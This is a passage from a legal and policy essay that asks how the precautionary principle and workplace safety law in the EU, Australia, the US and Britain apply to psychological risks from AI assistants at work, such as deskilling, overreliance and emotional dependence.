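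An authority that decides to act can still choose a mild measure. The Commission lists funding research and informing the public as possible responses, and accepts that doing nothing is sometimes right. Measures should also be consistent with those already taken in similar areas where the data are complete. This principle is a strong argument against banning chatbots to protect mental health at work. Employers must assess and reduce excessive workload, a well-documented hazard, but no authority bans demanding jobs. A chatbot ban based on a less certain hazard would therefore be hard to defend as consistent.

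The communication is guidance for public decision-makers, so it does not by itself oblige any employer to act. It also leaves the usual burden of proof largely in place. *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary, explains that in most cases consumers and their associations must show that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. Authorities may also shift the burden to a producer as a precaution, but only case by case.

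The Pfizer judgment concerned how much evidence a ban needs. Farmers had long added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed up growth. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans, so that related drugs would stop working in people. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made.

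*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes how incomplete the evidence against virginiamycin was. Denmark had already banned the antibiotic on the basis of a laboratory report. According to the report itself, there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought a full assessment impossible until someone had measured how much resistance passed from livestock to humans. A further Danish study, on live rats, offered new evidence of such a transfer, but the committee dismissed it as adding nothing.

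The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious its effects would be, but that they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a risk implies some probability of harm, and authorities may not aim for zero risk. Before acting, they must obtain a scientific assessment from experts who meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. They may depart from the experts' conclusion, as the Council did, but only for reasons of a comparable scientific level. The court left politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable and looked only for manifest errors.

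A companion case, brought by the company Alpharma, shows that the evidence need not concern the exact product. The Council had banned Alpharma's antibiotic without asking the committee about it. The court accepted this because the institutions already had opinions on related antibiotics and reliable reports on resistance in general. A regulator of AI could similarly argue for relying on evidence about earlier models, since each new model would be replaced before a long-term study of it finished. However, the regulator would have to show that the models are alike in whatever causes the harm.

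Pfizer was about whether the Council could act, and nobody asked the court to force the Council to act. The judgment is therefore good authority for a power to restrict AI use on incomplete evidence, but much weaker authority for a duty to do so.

### Does precaution forbid every option?

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Such a principle calls for regulation whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. But regulation carries plausible risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein accepts weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration's, which he thinks no reasonable person could reject.

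Regulation can itself do harm. It can take away benefits, as when long testing delays a useful medicine. It can lead people to substitutes with their own dangers, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It can also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein's example is a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over 200 million dollars a year. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might have led to more than 100 deaths a year. But some economists estimate that every 7 million dollars of regulatory cost leads to one death, which would mean up to 30 deaths a year from the new limit. Sunstein does not endorse that disputed estimate, but his argument only requires it to be plausible, because a strong precautionary principle applies to plausible harms.

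The objection also applies to AI at work. A ban on chatbots might protect employees' skills, but it might also add to the workload of already overstretched staff or lead them to use private accounts that nobody supervises.

One reply to Sunstein is that few people defend the principle he attacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions concern severe dangers, and that the harms from acting and from not acting are usually unequal. This reply works for the Rio Declaration but not for the Wingspread Statement, which is not limited to severe harms. The encyclopedia also disputes that weak versions are trivial, because in many historical cases opponents of regulation cited the lack of proof as a reason to wait even though there was already some evidence of harm.

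Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, gives a more thorough answer. He first explains why requiring a minimum of evidence is not enough. Suppose one study linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, and another found that overloaded staff became more stressed when their employer took the chatbot away. Both harms would meet a standard of "some scientific evidence", so a rule with that standard would recommend both banning the chatbot and keeping it.

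Steel's solution is proportionality, which means that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also justify rejecting it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. In the chatbot case, the ban fails the consistency test because of the evidence on stress. A weekly team meeting without screens would pass unless someone had comparable evidence that such meetings seriously harm people. If a monthly meeting worked equally well, efficiency would mean choosing that instead.

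Steel adds a more general requirement, that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. Regulators should therefore avoid decision rules that let them postpone action indefinitely while waiting for better data.

Steel's reply answers the charge of paralysis, because at least some precautions will usually pass his test. But it leaves open how much evidence to require, since he treats the knowledge condition as adjustable to the case. Manson raises a further worry in a review of Steel's book, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Steel wants caution to influence how scientists weigh evidence, which rule regulators apply and how governments choose that rule, so the same possible harm could count two or three times. For example, researchers might accept weak evidence that chatbots cause dependence because dependence is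 bad, and a regulator might then lower its own threshold for the same reason. The Commission tries to avoid this by separating scientists' prudence from decision-makers' precaution. A regulator can at least ask its experts how cautious their estimates already are.

### Is slow psychological harm "serious or irreversible"?

Rio Principle 15 protects the environment, so it applies to psychological harm only by analogy. Its phrase "serious or irreversible" is still useful, because many versions of the precautionary principle contain similar wording, and because a threatened harm needs only one of the two properties to qualify.

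Whether a diffuse harm is serious depends on whether one looks at each person or at the population as a whole. The Commission's guidelines support the population view, since they refer to the effect on the health of a given population, including its extent, persistence, reversibility and delay. Harm can also be rare but severe. Pfizer argued that resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems, and the court replied that protecting such patients was a legitimate aim. Emotional dependence might raise a similar issue if it severely affected a small number of users.

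"Irreversible" can mean several things. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time does not run backwards. He considers two narrower meanings. One concerns flexibility, where the value lies in keeping future choices open. The other concerns losses that are different in kind, or even unique. In the antibiotics case, the court called resistance "virtually irreversible". According to Manson's review, Steel in effect uses the word for damage that takes a long time to repair, and Manson asks how long is too long.

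By most of these standards, an individual's deskilling is only partly irreversible. An accountant who has stopped preparing accounts by hand can probably relearn how. A trainee who never learned has a harder task, because the years set aside for learning have passed. The argument from flexibility is stronger for a whole profession. If no one in a firm can still do the work without AI, no one can teach it, and the firm loses the option of going back. Overreliance seems easier to reverse because people can start checking answers again at any time, although they may not be able to undo a decision already made. Someone who stops depending on a chatbot may recover without regaining the friendships that lapsed in the meantime.

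Under the Commission's approach, harm need not be irreversible to justify action, but its reversibility affects which measures are proportionate. According to the communication, if effects appear ten or twenty years after exposure, authorities can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure, when the causal link is hardest to prove. There is more opportunity to act when a skill fades gradually, because an employer can notice the first signs and respond.

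### An invented calculation

One way to decide how much evidence is enough is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, *e* the share of the harm that the measure prevents, and *C* the cost of the measure. The expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *L*. The measure is worth taking if this exceeds *C*, which means that

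*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

The following figures are invented. An insurance company gives its claims handlers an AI assistant and wonders whether they will lose the ability to judge claims themselves. Each handler who lost this skill would suffer harm worth €2,000 in retraining and distress. The company could prevent half the harm by making everyone settle a few practice claims a year without the assistant, at a cost of €20 per employee. It should do so if it thinks each employee's chance of the harm is above 20 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 2 per cent.

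For an uncertain and diffuse harm, *p* is the probability that the assistant causes the harm at all, multiplied by the share of users who would then suffer it. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the assistant erodes skills and that, if it does, 10 per cent of users suffer the loss. Then *p* is 2.5 per cent and the exercise is worthwhile, even though the assistant is probably harmless. If only 5 per cent of users would suffer the loss, *p* falls to 1.25 per cent and the exercise is not worthwhile.

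Now suppose the company considers banning the assistant instead. A ban would prevent all of the harm and cost €20 per employee to enforce. But employees would lose an assistant that saves time and relieves stress, benefits worth €580 a year per employee to the company and the employee combined. The table shows how the threshold changes, and its last line covers an assistant whose benefits are worth €2,380.

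| Measure | *C* | *e* | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice claims | €20 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Ban, ignoring lost benefits | €20 | 1 | 1% |
| Ban, counting benefits of €580 | €600 | 1 | 30% |
| Ban, counting benefits of €2,380 | €2,400 | 1 | 120%, so never |

If the company leaves the benefits out of *C*, as in the second line, a ban appears to need less evidence than a few practice claims. Sunstein criticises this mistake, and it is especially misleading here because some of the benefits, such as relief from stress, are improvements in mental health.

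Even 30 per cent is too low to justify the ban if the practice claims are available instead. The ban costs €580 more than the practice claims, and the extra money prevents only the remaining half of the harm, so the ban is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 580 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 58 per cent. Steel's efficiency requirement also favours the cheaper measure unless there is a good reason for the drastic one.

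The formula is a rule of thumb, not a legal test, though Australian employers' duties also depend on likelihood, severity and cost. Its results are only as reliable as the values used. The Commission holds that protecting public health should outweigh economic considerations, and a regulator could reflect this by giving more weight to *L*. Doubling *L* halves the threshold for the practice claims to 1 per cent. Giving *L* too much weight, however, brings back Manson's catastrophe principle. At a loss of €2 million, a probability of 0.002 per cent is enough to justify the precaution, and almost any story about future harm will meet that threshold.

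The company can use the formula even though exact probabilities are missing when precaution is needed. It only has to judge whether *p* is above or below 2 per cent, which is much easier than estimating *p* itself. The same evidence might be more than enough to justify the exercise but far too little to justify the ban.

Even if the threshold is 2 per cent, a public authority could not rely on a guess of 3 per cent. Under the Pfizer judgment, it would need scientific grounds for its figure, such as studies of similar tools or of how people lose unpractised skills. A private company can introduce a cheap exercise without such grounds. The exercise may then supply some of them, because comparing the results of people who use the assistant often with those of people who rarely do would give the company a better basis for estimating *p*.

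## What must Australian employers do before harm is shown?

In Australia, the insurance company in the last example might have to introduce the practice claims. Australian safety law requires businesses to reduce risks to workers' health even before anyone falls ill. Every state and territory except Victoria has adopted a common set of model laws (Betzien, Gillman and Gamlin, *Recent developments in work health and safety law*, 2025). The New South Wales version is the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* (NSW Legislation, 2011).

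### From hazard to control

The Act places its main duty on any "person conducting a business or undertaking". The phrase covers companies, public bodies and self-employed people, but it usually means an employer. The employer must ensure the health and safety of workers while they are at work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Workers include contractors, apprentices and volunteers. The Act defines health as "physical and psychological health".

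An employer starts by looking for hazards and assessing the risks they create. It must then eliminate each risk, or minimise it if elimination is not reasonably practicable. Suppose an insurance company's claims handlers have a quota that leaves no time to check an AI assistant's recommendations, and the company notices that they approve nearly all of them. The company could eliminate the risk by removing the assistant. If that is not reasonably practicable, it could lower the quota, or have handlers decide some claims before they see the recommendation.

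Safe Work Australia (2026), the national body that develops the model laws, tells employers to identify how the AI they use might affect health and safety. It says the process for managing these risks is the same as for any other workplace hazard. Employers must also review their controls before a change, such as a software update, that is likely to bring new or different risks. According to Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* (2026), even updates that a software provider "pushes" to its customers can change the risks. This guidance partly settles when an update calls for a new assessment, a question still open in Germany. But an employer often cannot tell in advance how an update will change an assistant's answers.

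Employers must consult their workers, but they must control risks even before the two sides agree on how to assess them. In a disputed German case, the duty to control risks applies only after the two sides have agreed on a method.

### What "reasonably practicable" weighs

Section 18 of the Act defines "reasonably practicable" as what an employer could reasonably do at the time, after weighing all relevant matters, including the five listed in the section.

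| Matter | Question for the insurance company |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the hazard or risk | How many handlers will lose the ability to judge claims unaided? |
| Degree of harm | Will they become anxious or depressed, or only need some retraining? |
| What the employer knows, or ought reasonably to know | Are there complaints, test results, research findings or official guidance? |
| Availability and suitability of controls | Do practice claims preserve the skill, and do they add to an already heavy workload? |
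| Cost | Is it grossly disproportionate to the risk? |

Weak studies make likelihood and severity hard to estimate. But an employer cannot assume there is no risk just because it knows of none, since the Act also counts what it ought reasonably to have known. Employers are expected to know more as knowledge spreads. A single study of deskilling among doctors would probably not mean that a small accountancy firm ought to know about the problem. An employer has less excuse for missing official guidance. OHS Reps' *New Safe Work Australia Guidance*, an article on a website for workers' safety representatives, reports that the national guidance on AI lists low job demands, work intensification, excessive surveillance and fatigue among the possible hazards. Employers introducing an AI assistant now can read that guidance, which was not available in 2023.

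Codes of practice have a stronger effect in New South Wales. Betzien and colleagues explain that a 2025 reform requires employers to follow an approved code unless they can show that their own approach is at least as safe. Previously, codes were only guidance on what was reasonably practicable. If a code named deskilling as a hazard, an employer could hardly argue that the research was too uncertain to act on.

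Cost comes last. The Act tells employers to consider it only after they have assessed the risk and the ways of reducing it, and to ask whether it is grossly disproportionate. This favours precautions more than an even balance of costs and benefits would. In the earlier calculation, a measure was worthwhile if *p*, the probability of harm, exceeded *C* / (*eL*), the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If an employer may refuse a measure only when its cost is more than *k* times the expected benefit, the threshold falls to

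*p* > *C* / (*keL*).

For the practice claims, the original threshold was 2 per cent. It would fall to about 0.7 per cent if *k* were 3, and to 0.2 per cent if *k* were 10. The Act gives no value for *k*, and a court would weigh the five matters together without a formula. But the calculation shows why an employer may have to take a cheap measure on quite weak evidence.

The duty is therefore precautionary in effect, and it binds employers directly, whereas the Pfizer judgment only confirmed what public authorities may do. Punishing an employer requires much stronger evidence. A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was a risk and that the employer could reasonably have done more about it, but need not show that anyone was injured. If experts disagree about whether AI assistants erode skills at all, a prosecution based on that risk would probably fail.

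Prosecutions, including those for slow harms, also used to have to begin generally within two years of the regulator learning of an incident. Betzien and colleagues report that courts in New South Wales can now allow later cases in the interests of justice, and expect this to matter mainly for diseases that take years to appear, such as those caused by asbestos.

### Victoria's regulations on psychological health

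Victoria's own safety statute also requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable. Since 1 December 2025, the state's Occupational Health and Safety (Psychological Health) Regulations have set out what this duty means for psychological health. They define a psychosocial hazard as a factor in the design, systems, management or performance of work, or in dealings between people, that may cause a negative psychological response and so create a risk to health or safety. Because of the word "may", a factor can qualify before it has harmed anyone.

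Employers must identify such hazards so far as is reasonably practicable, and eliminate or reduce the risks. They may rely on information, instruction or training alone only if it is not reasonably practicable to change the work's management, systems, design or environment. If they combine training with other measures, training must not be the main one.

This rule could matter a lot for AI because a warning is the cheapest way for an employer to respond to overreliance. An employer might hold a one-hour course on chatbot errors but keep a quota that leaves employees no time to check for them. The course would not be enough if the quota put their health at risk and the employer could reasonably lower the quota.

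The regulations also require employers to review their controls when new information about a hazard becomes available to them, or when an employee reports a psychological injury or a psychosocial hazard. A convincing study of deskilling could therefore be a reason for a review even if no one at the firm has complained. The model regulations used elsewhere in Australia similarly define a psychosocial hazard as one that "may cause psychological harm", but they do not restrict training in the same way.

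Victoria does not yet have a specific law on AI at work. The law firm HSF Kramer reported in July 2026 that the state government had promised one against inappropriate and unfair uses of AI, including intrusive surveillance (*Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations*).

### The New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act

New South Wales has already written AI into its safety statute. The official record of NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025) shows that the government introduced the bill in November 2025, parliament passed it on 12 February 2026 and it received assent six days later.

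The new law defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". An earlier draft also included software. The law firm Mallesons reports in *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* that Parliament removed that word in response to concerns that it could cover email. A chat assistant is artificial intelligence, so it falls within the definition even though it does not manage anyone.

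The text of NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) adds two duties to the 2011 Act. Section 19(3)(c1) extends the wording of the general duty. Employers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the business's use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Section 21A is narrower and concerns only the allocation of work. Employers must ensure, to the same standard, that allocation by a digital work system does not put a worker's health at risk. They must also consider whether it creates any of these risks:

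- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

Employers have a duty to consider these risks without prior evidence that they exist. A warehouse operator that lets software distribute orders must consider whether the resulting workloads are excessive, even if nobody has complained.

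The law also gives more power to union officials who hold an entry permit. They can require an employer to provide "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law. According to Mallesons, they must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, and an employer can refuse if the assistance would break another law. An unjustified refusal can cost a company up to $66,770. A union that suspected a breach could use this power to find out, for example, how often claims handlers overrule an AI assistant, if the system records this, which would help show whether the handlers rely on the assistant too much.

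Most of these provisions did not take effect when the Act received assent. *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a page by the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, lists only three items as in force, all related to preparing guidelines on the unions' new power. In June 2026, SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* said the guidelines were still being developed, with three rounds of consultation planned. It said everything else would begin on a date to be announced, at least one month after the guidelines were published.

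Lawyers disagree about whether the government can bring the new duties into force before the guidelines are ready. Holding Redlich's *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026) described section 21A in late May as awaiting a start date. Another article from the firm argued that the government could start the duties before the guidelines were ready. Either way, sections 19(3)(c1) and 21A were not in force in mid-2026, and it is uncertain whether they had begun by December. Until they begin, the original general duty in section 19 applies.

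### Do the three effects fall under the general duty?

Section 21A does not name overreliance, deskilling or emotional dependence, and the way software allocates work does not usually cause them. For example, an employee who asks a chatbot for a first draft is giving work to the software. Deskilling could be an exception if a system sent every difficult claim to an AI model and left only routine ones for the staff, because that allocation would take away their practice with difficult claims. The first part of section 21A covers any risk to health from the allocation of work, so it could apply even though deskilling is not among the four listed risks.

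The general duty isn't limited to a list of hazards, so a hazard's absence from section 21A is no reason to ignore it. Mallesons reports that many commentators thought the duty already covered AI, and the state's treasurer told parliament that the bill was meant to "put beyond doubt" that it did. Ashurst, another law firm, advises employers to assess the risks in section 21A and any others relevant to their business. But the general duty protects health and safety, so it would cover each of the three effects only if that effect endangered someone's health.

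Overreliance fits this duty better than it fits the lists of psychosocial hazards. An electrician who follows a chatbot's wrong instructions may be electrocuted, which is a physical risk to a worker. Section 19 also requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their work does not endanger other people. If nurses accept wrong doses from an AI system, the danger to patients engages the duty even if the nurses suffer no distress. A paralegal who files invented citations may cost a client money, but that loss alone is not a risk to health.

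The employer's duty most easily covers deskilling when the work involves low job demands, a hazard named in the national guidance. An employee who only approves AI output all day may become bored and distressed, and the employer can recognise that hazard without establishing whether the employee has lost any skill. The duty is less likely to cover someone who has lost a skill but is content, though it may apply if the skill protects other people, as when a pilot has to take over from an automatic system.

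Where several parties share a duty, the Act requires each to fulfil it to the extent that it can influence and control the matter. An employer has little influence over emotional dependence on a companion app that an employee uses at home. It has more influence if it gives remote staff a chatbot to answer their questions and leaves them with hardly any human contact. Poor support is a recognised hazard, and the employer could reduce it by arranging regular conversations with colleagues, whether or not anyone has become attached to the chatbot.

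The Act also requires employers to monitor workers' health and workplace conditions to prevent illness, so far as is reasonably practicable. Reading workers' chatbot conversations for signs of dependence could itself become the excessive surveillance that section 21A requires employers to consider. An anonymous survey asking employees how much support they receive would be less intrusive.

It is also unclear whether section 19(3)(c1) covers private accounts like those in the Hamburg case. The section refers to the use of digital work systems "by the business or undertaking", so an employer could argue that an employee's own ChatGPT account is not used by the business. That argument would be weak if the employer encouraged such use, and it would not remove the original duty to provide safe systems of work.

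### The notice against the University of Technology Sydney

An Australian regulator can stop an employer from proceeding with a plan for job cuts to prevent psychological harm. In late 2024 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) began cutting costs to raise its surplus to $94 million by 2029, according to Betzien and colleagues. On 2 September 2025 it invited about 800 staff to meetings the next day about the possible loss of 150 academic jobs, and it planned to release the full proposal on 4 September. SafeWork NSW stopped the process on 2 September by issuing a prohibition notice, which forbids an activity until an inspector is satisfied that the employer has dealt with the risk.

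An inspector can issue such a notice under section 195 of the 2011 Act if they reasonably believe that an activity involves, or would involve, a serious risk to someone's health or safety "emanating from an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". The notice must state the basis for this belief, but the inspector does not need a medical diagnosis or a court's approval. The employer has 14 days to ask for an internal review, and the reviewer then normally has 14 days to decide.

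Only the exposure has to be imminent. A worker who is about to drill into asbestos faces an imminent exposure even if the disease would take decades to develop. This wording makes it easier to act on slow harms than the European Union's phrase "serious and imminent danger" does. An employee who uses an AI assistant every day is already exposed to whatever hazard it presents. The inspector would still need reasonable grounds to believe the risk was serious, which would be much harder to show for a gradual loss of skill.

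The regulator believed that UTS staff faced "a serious and imminent risk of psychological harm" from steps the university had taken and planned. The public evidence is thin. Pillay, in *SafeWork NSW and the High Court are reshaping redundancy*, writes that the intervention followed an anonymous complaint. Particle.news' *SafeWork NSW Halts UTS Job-Cut Rollout Over Psychosocial Risk*, a weak source because it is an automated news summary, lists unexpected meeting invitations among the inspectors' reasons. Neither account mentions a diagnosed illness. However, the regulator could draw on long experience of how sudden news of redundancy affects people, and it has no comparable experience of dependence on chatbots.

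The notice ordered UTS to consult staff as the law required and to include measures against psychosocial risks in any later release of the proposal, but it did not forbid job cuts. Doraisamy (2025) reported in *UTS seeking to find solutions amid order to pause job cuts* that the university remained committed to "full and meaningful consultation". SafeWork NSW lifted the notice after discussions with the university. Lawyers Weekly's *UTS to merge law, business faculties as part of proposed restructure* reports that the consultation then continued. According to HR Leader, by the end of September UTS had published a plan to discontinue 167 courses.

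Betzien and colleagues knew of no earlier prohibition notice against a redundancy process. The notice is a limited precedent because the regulator lifted it before any court had tested whether the inspector's belief was reasonable. But it shows that a regulator may treat the way an employer carries out a lawful decision as a psychological hazard. An employer that replaced part of a team's work with AI with only a day's warning could face a similar notice.

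For the slower effects of AI, an improvement notice is a more likely tool. It requires an employer to correct a breach by a certain date. To issue one, an inspector must reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the law, or has broken it and will probably do so again, but there need not be an imminent exposure or a serious risk. For example, an inspector could order a company to assess the risks of an AI assistant it had introduced without assessing them.

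SafeWork NSW is also paying more attention to mental health generally. It must now report on psychosocial complaints and enforcement every six months, and in October 2026 it began its largest operation on psychological safety at work, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette's *SafeWork NSW launches largest workplace psychological safety operation* (2026).

### Employers' objections

Some safety professionals object that the new duties are unnecessary because the general duty already covers AI. Celia Antonovsky, who chairs the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, complained that the bill ignores the fact that fatigue and psychological injury are the same risks "whether a task is assigned by a human or machine", as quoted in Mondaq's *Michael Byrnes is quoted in the article The legal implications*. The responsible minister, Sophie Cotsis, replied in parliament that the bill makes clear that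 managers remain responsible when they delegate tasks to an algorithm. Her reply justifies a clarification, but it does not explain why the law singles out work allocation and leaves AI's other effects to the general duty.

Employers also find the law vague. Mallesons points out that the law does not define "excessive or unreasonable" and that its definition of a digital work system may cover more personnel software than employers expect. Defenders of the law can answer that "reasonably practicable" is equally open-ended and that employers have long worked with it, helped by codes of practice. Open-ended wording also allows the law to apply to harms nobody has identified yet. An expert quoted in AHRI's *What NSW's Digital Systems Bill could mean for all Australian businesses* expects AI to have many unforeseen consequences that the law "may deliberately or inadvertently capture". But employers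 then cannot know in advance which consequences they will be held responsible for.

The unions' power of inspection has drawn the strongest opposition. Business groups fear that union officials could see internal emails, payroll data and personnel files. In *Heavy-handed AI rules set to slug NSW business*, Business NSW called for access to be limited to government inspectors and for nationally consistent laws. SafeWork NSW replies that permit holders could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one, and that only the right to demand assistance is new. This somewhat understates the change, because an official who cannot log in to a system or interpret its data gains little from the right to inspect it. Parliament addressed some of these concerns by adding notice periods and public consultation on the guidelines. The minister must also review the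 provisions if the national model laws later cover the same subject.

The UTS case prompted a different complaint, that employers answer to too many authorities at once. The university's vice-chancellor, Andrew Parfitt, told Times Higher Education, in *'Irreconcilable' pressures as watchdog derails UTS restructure*, that universities are "pulled in so many different ways". The university considered the cuts necessary for its finances, and AAP's *Safety watchdog hits pause on 400 university job cuts* noted that the notice further delayed a proposal the university had been holding since July. In the regulator's defence, the pause lasted only weeks and changed how the university consulted its staff without preventing it from saving money. A longer pause would be harder to justify on such limited evidence.

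The opposition Liberal and National parties have promised to repeal the Digital Work Systems Act if they win the next state election, due in March 2027. Repeal would remove section 21A and the unions' right to assistance. The general duty would remain, and it is the source of most of what Australian law currently requires of employers about overreliance, deskilling and emotional dependence.

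## What must regulators prove in the United States and Britain?

Employers in the United States also have a general duty to keep workers safe, but it covers much less psychological harm than Australia's, and the regulator has to prove more. In Britain, the regulator can act against an employer for failing to assess stress properly, but an employee who sues for compensation must show that the employer could have foreseen that this particular employee would become ill.

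### The American general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free from "recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, "death or serious physical harm". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, relies on this general duty clause when no specific rule covers a danger. An employer can contest a citation before a judge and then before an independent review commission, OSHRC. OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Pepperidge Farm, Inc* (1997) lists four elements that OSHA must prove:

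1. A condition or activity in the workplace presents a hazard to employees.
2. The employer or its industry recognises the hazard.
3. The hazard is causing, or is likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. There are feasible means to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*, OSHA must prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the violation more likely than not occurred. It must also show that the employer knew or should have known of the violation. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* gives the four-part test as one reason the clause accounts for so few of OSHA's citations.

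OSHA does not always have to wait for an injury, because the clause covers hazards "likely to cause" harm. But the harm must be "physical", which excludes most purely psychological harm. Ayers, an editor of the *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine*, finds it unsettled whether the clause covers depression or post-traumatic stress disorder caused by bullying or harassment. He sees the wording as an obstacle but thinks courts may one day read it more broadly. The law firm Ogletree Deakins is more confident that OSHA can address psychological risks, giving as examples violence, severe harassment and other traumatic events, especially those linked to physical injuries.

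A recent case about violence fits this pattern. In *Cedar Springs Hospital, Inc. v. Occupational Health and Safety Review Commission* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a $13,494 fine against a psychiatric hospital whose patients had attacked staff. OSHA had named seven measures the hospital should have taken, including radios, adequate staffing and a discussion after each incident. These measures might also protect employees from trauma, but OSHA's case rested on the danger of physical attack. A specific rule on violence in health care is unlikely to replace the clause soon. JD Supra's *OSHA and NY Workplace Violence Update in Health Care* reports that the government moved the proposed rule to its list of long-term actions in 2025.

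OSHA could try to regulate stress on the basis of its physical effects, such as heart disease, but it would have to prove that the work was likely to cause them. OSHRC interprets physical harm quite broadly. It has counted hearing loss and a permanent blue discoloration of the skin from airborne silver, even though neither necessarily causes pain or stops anyone from working. Losing a skill probably wouldn't count, even though it is a lost ability like hearing loss, because an accountant who can no longer prepare accounts unaided has suffered no visible or measurable change to the body.

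The clause would cover overreliance if it endangered workers physically. Unlike the Australian duty, it protects only the employer's own employees, so it would not cover a danger to patients or customers.

### Significant risk and the Benzene decision

OSHA can also issue a standard, a detailed rule for many workplaces at once. The Act's wording is wider for standards, which are meant to provide "safe or healthful" employment, a phrase not expressly limited to physical health. OSHA has no standard on psychological hazards, and to issue one it would have to pass a test the Supreme Court set in 1980.

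In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a new workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the permitted concentration in air from 10 parts per million to 1, on the assumption that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise. The Court reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so OSHA must find that a workplace poses a significant risk of harm before regulating it.

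The Court illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer would clearly not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times greater than the first, and the Court left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them.

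Both examples concern death, so they are hard to apply to milder harms. Suppose one in 200 employees who used a chatbot at work became severely dependent on it. That risk would be five times the fatal risk in the Court's second example, but the Court did not explain how much more common a harm less serious than death must be.

OSHA must show that a significant risk is more likely than not to exist. It does not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it may make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists support them. But "more likely than not" is a much higher threshold than the one in the earlier insurance company calculation, where a 25 per cent chance that an AI assistant erodes skills was enough to justify a few practice claims a year. OSHA could probably not base a standard on that figure, because the assistant would more likely than not be harmless.

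### How OSHA proved a gradual harm in a biscuit factory

The *Pepperidge Farm* case shows how much evidence OSHA may need for a harm that develops slowly and has several causes. At the company's factory in Downingtown, Pennsylvania, employees stood at conveyor belts, using one thumb to slide paper cups off a stack and the other hand to fill them with biscuits. A government ergonomist, an expert on fitting work to the human body, estimated that two groups of workers averaged about 17,500 and 20,800 repetitive movements a day. Many workers developed painful disorders of the hands, wrists and arms. The most common was carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure on a nerve in the wrist causes numbness, pain and weakness.

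After inspecting the factory in 1988, OSHA alleged 389 violations and proposed penalties of nearly $1.4 million, according to OSHRC's summary of the case. Of this, $875,000 was for repetitive movements, for which OSHA alleged a separate violation for each of 175 workers.

The company objected that nobody could tell it how many movements were too many. It also pointed out that age, diabetes, pregnancy and hobbies such as gardening can contribute to the same disorders, and that some people are more susceptible than others. OSHRC replied that many occupational diseases have these features, so accepting the objection would mean the clause covered none of them. It accepted that a safe threshold may matter more when an injury is only a possibility, but people at Downingtown were already injured.

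| Evidence | What it showed | Company's objection | OSHRC's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 68 employees had disorders in 1986–88, and company doctors often blamed the work | Many complaints were ordinary aches | Nerve tests can confirm carpal tunnel syndrome, and many workers had needed surgery |
| Rates of illness | 7 new cases of carpal tunnel syndrome per 100 workers a year, against about 0.15 per 100 women in a study in Minnesota | Reporting had increased over time, and the workers had other risk factors | Nothing suggested that other causes were common enough to explain the gap |
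| Doctors' expert opinions | Three of four experts accepted that repetitive work could cause some of the injuries | "Comfortable and customary" movements do no harm | Workers had complained about the speed of the lines |
| Population studies | Some linked repetitive work to the disorders | A link does not prove a cause | Such studies are useful if read with caution |

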